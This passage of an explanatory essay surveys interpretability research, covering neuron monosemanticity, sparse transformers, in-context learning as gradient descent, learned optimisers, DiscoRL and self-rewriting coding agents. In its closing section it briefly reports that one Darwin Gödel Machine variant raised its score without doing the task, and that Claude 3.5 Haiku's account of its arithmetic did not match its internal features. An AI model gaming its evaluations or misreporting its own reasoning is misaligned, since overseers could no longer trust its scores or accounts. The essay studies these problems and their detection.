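Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and reconstructed the modular addition network, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that much of the excitement came from people outside the field, while interpretability researchers thought the essay was fine.

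A common theme is easy to find after the fact. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. These look unrelated until one notices that Italy makes or grows all of them. But Italy produces many things, and a determined person could probably link almost any five objects. The theme is informative only if it predicts what else will activate the neuron and what won't.

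Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on the threshold for "one thing" and on how many weak activations one includes. He gives a rough number partly because early readers wanted one, but thinks it matters much more why several things share a neuron. He also suggests treating a neuron's two or three meanings as one group, since the network presumably treats them as similar. This suggestion is harder to test, because the only evidence that the meanings are similar may be that they share a neuron. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the famous neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

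His colleagues supplied more of the missing tests on November 10. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends each word to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. For every word, the team silenced the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of what these neurons contribute to ordinary predictions comes from their strongest activations.

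They then grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes", based on which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used the result. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Grouping activations this way is a better basis for counting a neuron's jobs than judging whether a list of texts looks coherent, though the team still had to choose how finely to divide the groups. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

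AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the team tested what someone could do with them:

- A judge model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Where a neuron was highly active, simulating its activity from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.
- Agents wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

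The 95% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. A description as vague as "American places" would probably distinguish most passages about Colorado from random ones. The other two results are stronger evidence, since it would be hard to predict from a vague description how active a neuron is on each word or what would activate it most.

Work from the Anthropic Fellows programme independently supported part of the argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking program and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have little in common, but the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and the neuron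 promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. So a neuron that looks polysemantic from its inputs may have one clear effect, although a researcher can't predict from that effect alone when the neuron will be active.

### From readable neurons to a readable procedure

Even a neuron with only one function can be part of different algorithms. The neuron in the one-neuron network carries the amount by which x exceeds y whether the network returns the larger number or the smaller, so a correct label for it doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. Likewise, good descriptions of individual neurons in the rearrangement networks and in Llama3-8B's arithmetic didn't show how the neurons combine.

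Nanda's broader objection also concerns combinations of neurons. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. A list of what each neuron does separately would not mention the plan. A complete account therefore has to include the connections between neurons, and a safety guarantee has to cover combinations that nobody has yet seen.

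Processing even one word involves a large number of neurons. The researchers at inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's paper. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Those 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs probably don't interact in any important way, but a list of labels doesn't show which ones do.

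They also found that Goodfire's figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B leaves out an expert that is always active. Counting it raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from about 8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked unusually selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens by type. The team had not yet checked this in the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. These results concern sparsity rather than meaning, so they don't contradict the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

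Cammarata answers the problem of scale by comparing interpretation to a crossword, in which every solved word limits the possibilities for its neighbours. If a researcher knows what feeds a neuron and what uses its output, fewer explanations of that neuron will fit, so he thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts related to, say, deception. He also now thinks of neurons less as detectors of objects and more as "control flow", parts that let some information through and hold other information back. That is closer to describing a procedure, and the modes in the companion paper are a first step towards such a description. He calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

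Crossword clues, however, are independent of one another, which helps expose mistakes. If agents label a neuron partly from its neighbours' labels, one error could make the next seem more plausible. Researchers could test the combined explanation by checking whether it predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs, especially unusual ones. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that the field's original aims included anticipating harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A small average loss on ordinary text could hide a large failure on a rare kind of prompt.

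When a model recalls a fact, the individual neurons may be readable even though the way they combine is complicated. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that most of these represent concepts related to the fact. A researcher can therefore see what kind of information the model is using. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they also used neurons to help an auditor find behaviours hidden in modified models, a task that doesn't require a complete account of how the neurons combine.

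Even perfect labels for every MLP neuron would leave attention unexplained. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that he expects researchers to need several tools, including one for attention and another for the residual stream. He already considers the MLP blocks fairly tractable.

### Training a network to be readable

Another approach is to make a network's connections easier to follow from the start of training. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. This method limits the connections in the network itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active at once in an imitation of the network.

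To find the circuit for a task, the team removed as many parts as possible, replacing their activations with average values, while keeping good performance on the task. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The network did this in four steps:

1. It recorded single and double quotation marks separately.
2. One neuron in the first MLP block combined these records to detect a quotation mark of either kind, and another distinguished double marks from single ones.
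3. An attention head used the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.
4. The network used the copied signal to predict the matching mark.

This reconstruction covers attention and how the parts combine. The few connections involved could still do the task after the team removed the rest of the network, and the network failed without them. Across the team's tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks with the same overall loss.

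The tasks were very simple, though, and a network that is readable on 20 such tasks could still do many other things that nobody has traced. Gao and colleagues also estimate that a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of equal ability. Larger sparse networks offered a better balance between ability and readability, but the team had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than a modern language model has.

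Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests that readability need not always require such a large sacrifice, since engineers had made the architectural changes to help deep networks learn and the clearer neurons were a side effect. But he judged that network mainly by its neurons, while Gao's team at OpenAI judged theirs by whether a whole circuit was small enough to follow. The team also tried to link a sparse network to an existing ordinary one by training the sparse one alongside it, with translations between their activations. In early experiments, they changed a feature in the sparse network and carried the change over to the ordinary one, whose behaviour changed roughly as they intended.

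## Networks that learn their own way of learning

The networks described so far did all their learning in training, so their finished parameters contained the procedure that would produce every later answer. Some networks keep learning after training. A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed, and a few networks exist only to train other networks. The fixed parameters of these networks contain a way of learning, and the result of that learning depends on data that may not exist yet when someone inspects the parameters.

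### One step of gradient descent in one attention layer

A language model given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will usually supply the French. Induction heads explain how models continue repeated patterns, but here the answer appears nowhere in the prompt. One proposal is that the network runs gradient descent on the examples as it reads them and keeps the result in its activations. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) worked out this proposal for linear regression in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*.

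In the simplest case, each example is a pair of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follows a hidden rule y = wx. The learner has to estimate w from N examples and predict y for a test input t. The loss is

L(w) = (1/2N)·Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w by

Δw = (η/N)·Σ yᵢ·xᵢ,

so the prediction for the test input is

Δw·t = (η/N)·Σ yᵢ·(xᵢ·t).

An attention layer can compute the same sum. At each position, it uses its weights to form a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it multiplies that position's query by each example's key, multiplies each result by that example's value, and adds everything up. Suppose each position holds both numbers of one pair, and the weights select x as the key and the query and y as the value. For the test position, the layer then adds up yᵢ·(xᵢ·t), and one more weight supplies the factor η/N, without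 the estimate of w appearing anywhere in the network.

The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow y = 2x. With a test input of 3 and η = 0.2, one step of gradient descent raises w from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction is 3. In the attention layer, multiplying the query by the keys gives 3 and 6. Weighting these by the values gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and multiplying by the same 0.1 also gives 3. The right answer is 6, so one step moves the prediction halfway there from 0.

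A second layer can take a second step, because the first layer also updates the examples. It subtracts the new model's prediction from each y, which leaves (1, 1) and (2, 2), the part still unexplained. The same weights then add 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5. A second step of ordinary gradient descent raises w to 1.5, which also predicts 4.5. (In the published construction the layer subtracts at the test position too, so the network has to reverse the sign at the end.)

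### What trained toy models learned

The construction shows that an attention layer can implement gradient descent, but not that training produces one that does. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on a new random regression problem each time, with ten examples of ten input numbers each. They compared it with one step of gradient descent at the best learning rate. The predictions were almost identical, and so were the weights after a correction for an arbitrary scale factor. Both methods also got worse in the same way when the inputs went beyond the training range. This is stronger evidence than their similar accuracy on ordinary problems, where several methods could do well.

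Networks with more layers are harder to describe. Five trained layers did better than five plain steps of gradient descent. The team could match them with a variant, GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to allow for a loss that is steeper in some directions than in others. But this required tuning two numbers for every layer, and the simple comparison of weights no longer worked.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a second-order method rather than gradient descent. Such a method uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. GD++ also corrects for curvature, so the two accounts may be closer than their names suggest. For the simplest case, according to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues proved that the best possible setting of the transformer they studied performs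 one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which the step size can differ from one direction to another.

The construction also differs from ordinary transformers in two ways. First, it omits softmax, the function that ordinary transformers use to turn the products of queries and keys into positive weights that add up to 1. With softmax, a single attention head could not match gradient descent, but two heads came much closer, apparently because one can subtract the distortion that softmax introduces in the other. Second, it puts each example's input and output at the same position, whereas in real text they sit at different positions. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer network seemed to copy each output next to its input in the first layer and take one gradient step in the second.

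They call their networks mesa-optimisers, as Taufeeque's team did for its Sokoban network. The label is better supported here, at least for the single layer, because the network reduces an exactly known quantity, the squared error on the examples in its prompt.

### The objection from real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that two claims are easy to confuse. The first is that some setting of a transformer's parameters makes it perform gradient descent on its prompt. The second is that training on ordinary text leads to such a setting. The toy models were trained only on regression problems in a fixed format, so they support only the first claim.

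Their simplest test of the stronger claim was whether the order of the examples matters. A gradient step averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. But when the team gave LLaMA-7B, an open language model, eight categorized news stories in ten different orders and asked it to categorize another, its output probabilities varied considerably, and more than when the team trained the model on the same stories with order-sensitive methods.

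This is evidence against the textbook version of gradient descent, though perhaps not against its variants. Each position in a language model can draw only on earlier positions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, reports that under this restriction the construction becomes online gradient descent, which uses the examples one after another and may never settle on the best answer.

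Shen and colleagues also compared prompting a model with examples to fine-tuning it, or training it further, on the same examples. A prompted model and a fine-tuned one shared fewer of their ten most probable next words than a model given the same examples in two different orders. Fine-tuning on eight news stories gave an accuracy of 42%, and it took 512 stories to reach 69%. The team suggests that a prompt's examples may mainly help the model recognise a task it has already learned. However, fine-tuning changed the model's own parameters, either all of them or some in one layer, whereas the proposal concerns a small implicit model in the activations. The team could not search for every such model and concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

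Another, weaker objection is that LLaMA has far fewer weights near zero than the hand-built version, in which more than 99.99% of the key and query weights would be zero for a model of LLaMA's size. But the same calculation can have few zeros when written in other coordinates, just as the multiplication network looked messy until Nguyen rearranged the numbers.

The question is still open, as *Beyond the Black Box* states. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the gradient-descent account to classification with ordinary softmax attention. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) instead belongs to a line of work that treats the examples as evidence about which task is at hand. The two accounts may be compatible, since a network could use gradient-descent steps to approach the answer that the examples justify under Bayesian inference. To decide what a language model does, researchers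 need evidence about the steps it takes, and so far they have good evidence of that kind only for toy models.

### Taking apart a learned optimiser

In a transformer that learns from its prompt, the learner and the thing it changes are the same network. Learned optimisers separate them. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes of parameters, and people designed all the usual ones. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained recurrent networks to do the job instead. For each parameter x of the network under training, the optimiser receives the gradient g, updates its own state h, and changes x:

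h(k+1) = F(h(k), g(k))

x(k+1) = x(k) + w·h(k+1)

An outer round of training adjusted F and w to keep the average loss over a whole run low. The team studied the best optimiser for each of four problems, the largest being to train an 82,250-parameter network to recognise handwritten digits. All four achieved a lower average loss than three standard optimisers, each of which the team had tuned across 2,500 settings.

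To find out why, the researchers held the state fixed and plotted the change in x against the gradient. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. The learned optimisers altered that line in the same recognisable ways that hand-designed optimisers do.

| Device | Effect on the line | In the learned optimisers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | The ends flatten, so one huge gradient can't cause a huge change | Used more on problems that produce large gradients |
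| Momentum | The whole line shifts, so x keeps moving the way it was going | Found on all four problems |
| Learning-rate schedule | The slope changes as training goes on | Found on two problems |
| Learning-rate adaptation | The slope becomes shallower after large gradients | Found on all four, through a new mechanism |

The researchers then looked for fixed points, states in which the optimiser would stay if the gradient did not change. Near a fixed point, F is almost linear, and the equations reduce to those of momentum. One number in these equations determines how long past gradients influence the updates, and in some optimisers it exactly matched the best value for hand-tuned momentum. The schedules arose because the state drifts from its starting value towards a fixed point, even if every gradient is zero, and changes the slope as it moves.

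The new mechanism also depends on fixed points. RMSProp, a standard optimiser, lowers the learning rate by keeping a running average of squared gradients. In the learned optimisers, each constant gradient has its own fixed point, and these points form an S-shaped curve. A run of large gradients pulls the state towards one end of the curve, where the slope is shallower.

This is a convincing list of parts, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues say that they lack "a holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together. They suggest that someone might extract a compact optimiser, but they did not build one from the listed parts to see whether it would perform as well. These optimisers have therefore not been tested in the way that InceptionV1's curve detectors were, when a replica of them performed successfully.

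### DiscoRL

Someone still has to define the loss that an optimiser minimises. In reinforcement learning, this is the harder part to design, because rewards may come long after the moves that earned them. DQN, a well-known method, trains an agent to estimate its future reward. If a move earns 1 and the agent estimates a future reward of 5 from the position it reaches, the target for the earlier estimate is 6 (less if later rewards count for less). Using one prediction as the target for another is called bootstrapping, and people designed the formula for the target.

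Google DeepMind's DiscoRL replaces the formula with a separate network, the meta-network. The team published it in *Nature* and describes it on the project page *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). Besides choosing moves, each agent outputs lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. The meta-network takes in a stretch of the agent's experience, including its outputs and rewards, and produces targets for the agent's choices and for those extra numbers. Gradient descent then moves the agent's outputs towards the targets. One version, Disco103, has 754,778 parameters, according to *disco-103*, Asystemoffields's conversion of the released weights to another software library.

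The search for a good rule began with random parameters, and so with a useless rule. Many agents, each in its own environment, learned from the same meta-network. The team then calculated how a slight change to each of the meta-network's parameters would have altered the agents' learning and therefore their later rewards. It adjusted the parameters in the direction that raised rewards, and repeated the process. In symbols, the meta-gradient is

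∇J(η) ≈ E[(∇_η θ)·(∇_θ J)],

where η now stands for the meta-network's parameters, θ for an agent's, J for the reward, and E for an average over agents and their experience. The first factor describes how the rule affects what the agent becomes, and the second how that affects its reward.

Disco57, which the team found using 57 Atari games, outscored the published human-designed rules on those games. Because the search had optimised it for them, its results elsewhere are more informative. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a detailed summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that Disco57 also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. It came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack. To find Disco103, the team added ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks to the search,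 which took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better everywhere else, and in Sokoban it came close to MuZero, a leading system that plans with a learned model of the game.

The advantage may not carry over to small experiments. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained small agents on six human-designed games for 4 million steps each, compared with 200 million in DeepMind's Atari tests. DQN had the higher average score on four of the games and Disco103 on two. The comparison is rough because there were five agents per game, with large differences between them. DeepMind had also developed Disco103 with much larger agents that learned from images.

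People also shaped the rule more than the word "discovered" implies. In a commentary in *Nature*, Lehman (2025) notes that researchers designed the space of possible rules and that the search moved through it by small improvements. He thinks this approach effectively excludes radically different ideas of reinforcement learning, and that language models able to write new algorithms as code might explore a wider range of algorithms.

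### What the invented predictions mean

The DeepMind team found that in Disco57 the numbers with no assigned meaning often spike before important events, such as a large reward. They contain information about how undecided the agent's future choices will be, and they depend on different parts of the screen from those that affect its choice of move or its estimate of reward. When the researchers disturbed the later predictions, the targets for earlier ones changed considerably, so the meta-network had discovered a form of bootstrapping by itself.

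These findings show what the predictions are about and that the rule uses them, but not the steps by which the meta-network turns predictions and rewards into targets. *Paper Notes* also observes that there is still no clean theory of what each signal represents. *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, from 2022, got further with a simpler learned rule by analysing one learned component and deriving an explicit formula from it. Unlike that rule, Disco103 keeps a memory from one update to the next, and DeepMind's published analysis did not examine the effect of this memory.

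### One rule with different histories

In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) examined the meta-network's memory, which consists of activations that the network carries forward through an agent's whole training. Luo kept Disco103's parameters fixed and interfered only with this memory, mostly in small games such as Catch, in which the player moves a paddle to meet a falling ball.

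Multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the best strategy unchanged, but it can disrupt a learning rule. With its memory working, Disco103 trained good players of Catch with rewards anywhere from a thousandth of their normal size to a thousand times it. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, Disco103 failed with rewards much smaller than normal.

Luo then gave new agents with tiny rewards a memory taken from another agent's training. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, the new agents reached these averages:

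| Source of the memory | Memory free to change | Memory restored after every update |
|---|---|---|
| Training with equally tiny rewards | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Training with rewards a million times larger | 0.53 | 0.02 |

So the same rule, with the same parameters and on the same game, produced players ranging from near-perfect to barely better than chance. The lowest score required an artificial intervention, since the memory can normally change. The effect also depends on the game. In a simplified version of Breakout, erasing the memory did not narrow the range of rewards that the rule could handle.

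Disco103 and DQN both learn partly from a store of past experience kept outside the network. When Luo reversed the controls halfway through training, Disco103 seemed to adapt much better than DQN. After Luo reduced DQN's store to the same size as Disco103's, DQN did slightly better. Disco103's apparent advantage came from how long each system kept its old data, and an inspector who looked only at the learning rules would have missed this.

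### What an inspector has to read

Even a complete reconstruction of a learning rule is not enough to determine what the system will learn. The attention layer in the regression example is fully understood, and with the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) it predicts 3 for a test input of 3. With (1, −4) and (2, −8), the same weights predict −6. The parameters contain neither these predictions nor the lines that the layer fitted. Finding out what such a system has learned requires records made during or after the learning.

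| System | Stays fixed | Changes as it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer learning from a prompt | All its parameters | Its activations |
| Learned optimiser | The optimiser's parameters | The optimiser's state and the parameters of the network it trains |
| DiscoRL | The meta-network's parameters | The meta-network's memory, the agent's parameters and the store of experience |

The last two systems each produce a new network that has learned its own procedure. Understanding Disco103 would not explain how an agent it trained plays Sokoban. That would require a separate reconstruction, like those done for Sokoban networks trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and another for each agent that learned a different procedure.

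Reading the fixed parameters can still establish limits on learning before it begins. Whatever the examples, a single layer of linear attention with the weights derived above can fit only a straight line through the origin. If an optimiser's response flattens at both ends, one extreme gradient will not move a parameter very far. Such limits would be especially useful for a system that goes on learning after release, because they apply to data that nobody has collected yet. However, these limits came from rules simple enough to write down or plot, and no comparable limits seem to exist for Disco103.

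## Agents that rewrite their own program

Disco103 and the learned optimisers change a network's parameters without changing any code. Other systems improve by rewriting code, and their changes are in some ways easier to follow than those in a trained network.

### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary method for dealing with its environment, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the rewards, what the machine's makers know about the environment, and the machine's starting code.

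The machine tries to maximise its expected future reward,

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where t is the present step, T is the last step of the machine's life, r is the reward at each step, and E is an average over what might happen. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making it now gives a higher u than leaving the code as it is. When it finds such a pair, the machine makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher as well.

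The machine keeps searching if it doesn't adopt a rewrite, so before adopting one it must prove that doing so is better than continuing to search. Suppose a rewrite has an expected reward of 110, and the present code would bring 100 if it never changed. If the searcher would soon find another rewrite worth 120, then waiting is worth nearly 120. The machine can't prove that taking the 110 now is better, so it waits. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, given the machine's axioms and resources.

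The main limitation comes from Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine has to ignore useful changes that it can't prove useful, and with limited time and memory it will miss many more. Schmidhuber answers that people can't do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, but engineers routinely find improvements by testing changes they haven't proved useful.

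Each rewrite would come with a proof that it helps, which would record the reasons for the change better than any trained network does. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), however, implementing this was not feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the best-known of those agents don't prove that their rewrites help.

### Trying changes and keeping an archive

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested each change instead of proving that it would help, which they consider impossible in practice. A tool for running tests, for example, might help an agent built on one language model but confuse one built on another.

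Their system produces a family of coding agents. Each agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the ordinary program that supplies its prompts, tools and control flow. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
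2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The agents can rewrite their prompts, tools and workflow, but not the language model's parameters or the code that chooses parents and maintains the archive.

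Rewriting an agent is a programming task, so Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself. They tested this by having the first agent make all the modifications. Scores rose early on, but the gains soon tapered off. The archive also helped. In a version without it, each agent could build only on the latest working one, so a bad change made later improvements harder. With the archive, the search could pass through weak agents or return to old ones, and the line that led to the best agent on one benchmark included two drops in score.

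### Three edits

The first agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. To correct one line in a 500-line file, the model had to reproduce the other 499, and any mistake could break code unrelated to the task. Several agents therefore proposed ways to edit parts of a file, and Zhang and colleagues published two of the results, numbered 6 and 24.

Agent 6 gained commands to insert, delete or replace single lines, and another to replace a piece of text wherever it occurs. Agent 24 gained a command that replaces a piece of text only if it occurs exactly once. If "return 0" appears in two functions and only one is wrong, Agent 6's text command changes both. Agent 24's command makes no change, so the model has to quote enough of the surrounding code to identify the right one.

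Agent 6's tool also has a flawed safety check. It rejects a partial edit if the first three or last three lines of the file come out less than 70% similar to what they were. Adding a function to the end of a file usually replaces all of the last three lines, so the tool would normally refuse this common edit. Zhang and colleagues use Agents 6 and 24 to show that the same idea can perform very differently depending on how an agent implements it. Agent 24 became the ancestor of many later improvements.

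Another edit changed the workflow instead of a tool. The agent made several attempts at a task, and a language model judged which was best. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success and the attempts were independent, three attempts would include at least one success 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). The gain depends on how reliably the judge picks a successful attempt.

### How much the agents improved

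Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tasks require changes to existing Python projects, often across several files, and Polyglot has smaller tasks in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, the best agent solved 30.7% and the first 14.2%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

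Choosing the best of many agents by their scores favours lucky ones, so their results on tasks not used to select them are more informative. The agent that the system developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The one it developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

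The team also put other language models into the scaffold that the system had developed on SWE-bench:

| Language model | SWE-bench score, first scaffold | SWE-bench score, final scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used during the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

All three models improved, so the edits were not merely tailored to one of them. But the same code added 10 points for one model and about 40 for another, even though the two had started with nearly equal scores. That difference comes from the models' parameters, which the agents never changed, so no one could have predicted it by reading the scaffold's code.

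### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

Later systems relax some of these limits. Getting better at marking essays does not make an agent better at programming, so the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that an agent that improves at its tasks also improves at modifying itself fails outside coding. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this by combining an agent that performs tasks and an agent that modifies the system in a single program that can rewrite all of itself. The system keeps the archive but can now also change how it generates modifications. To explain a late edit, a reader would therefore need to know which version of the modifying agent made it.

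The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from 2025, changes how the search chooses parents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that it judges an agent by the performance of all its descendants. An agent that scores 40% but whose descendants average 50% would be a better parent than one that scores 45% but whose descendants average 35%. Its inventors proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate it from the descendants produced so far.

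*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a task. The program that finishes a task may therefore differ from the one that started it, and an inspector who kept only the released version would miss any changes made during the task.

All these systems mainly edit scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues imagined agents that rewrite their own training scripts to produce a new language model, but left this for later because training is expensive. On a smaller scale, some systems help set their own parameters. In 2021, Metz and colleagues trained a learned optimiser partly by using it on itself.

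If an agent retrained its own model, its code edits could be much easier to understand than the resulting changes to the model. Suppose the agent changed one line of its training script to raise the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.002. A reviewer could read that edit in a second, but it would alter almost every parameter of the resulting model. To find out what the new model had learned, researchers would have to analyze it from scratch, using the same methods as for any other network.

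### Searching for programs with AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues introduced in June 2025, also uses language models to rewrite code, but it rewrites solutions to a user's problem rather than its own program. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user describes the problem in words and supplies a simple starting program. The user typically provides an evaluator too, which is a program that scores solutions. For a scheduling problem, the starting program might assign jobs to computers in order of arrival, and the evaluator might measure how much capacity goes unused.

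*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve searches for programs. It keeps a population of programs, and a language model modifies some of the better ones. An evaluator scores the new versions, and the process repeats. An engineer can read, test and edit the resulting program before using it, whereas a network trained for the same task would be a set of parameters that still had to be deciphered.

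| System | What it can rewrite | What decides whether a change is good |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All of its own software | A proof |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | Scores on programming tasks |
| Hyperagents | Its scaffold and its method of modifying itself | Scores on the chosen tasks |
| AlphaEvolve | A separate program that solves the user's problem | The user's evaluator |

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses of AlphaEvolve in data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix-multiplication kernels, the low-level programs that do much of the arithmetic in neural networks. Faster kernels make it cheaper to train language models, including any that AlphaEvolve might use later. A program search can therefore help produce its successor without editing its own code or parameters.

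Much of the work goes into specifying what counts as a solution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months finding constraints they had not stated and adjusting the scoring so that AlphaEvolve moved towards valid answers. A readable program helps because experts can see how it got its score and tell which requirement is missing.

### What a readable record is worth

A reader can predict from agent 6's code alone that its tool will usually reject a new function at the end of a file. To make a comparable prediction about a trained network, researchers first have to find out what its parts represent. The archive also preserves the order of the changes, so a reviewer can trace any feature back to the agent that introduced it. The saved versions of the code showed that one variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine had raised its score without doing the task.

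The record is less informative about why the model proposed each change. It includes each proposal in words, and in the one behind agent 6 the model recommends small edits because they preserve unrelated code. That is a good reason for the feature, but it may not be what led the model to suggest it. Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave a sensible account of how it added 36 and 59, but its internal features did not match that account. Comparing two versions of the scaffold does not reveal why the model proposed finer editing and not, for example, a better search tool, because that depends on the model's parameters.

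Length is another problem. The change that produced agent 6 lengthened the editing tool's file from 155 lines to 317 and the test file from 85 to 262. A programmer can review that in an afternoon, but if all 80 agents in a run made changes of that size, they would add about 27,000 lines. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make a system's logic increasingly hard to interpret.

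Other AI projects already produce far more text than that. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Claude's computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and involved 13 million lines. Reading them at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 450 days.

Nobody has to read every step of a formal proof, because a proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Readers can concentrate on the definitions and the statement of the theorem. An agent's scaffold can rarely be checked this way, because nobody has written down exactly what a good agent should do in every situation. Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include, so people have to read the code to check the rest.

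### An algorithm that a model found and people explained

Mathematics is a good test of whether people can understand what an AI system has devised, because the result is already in writing. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) presents faster algorithms for two famous problems. An internal Anthropic model found the main idea.

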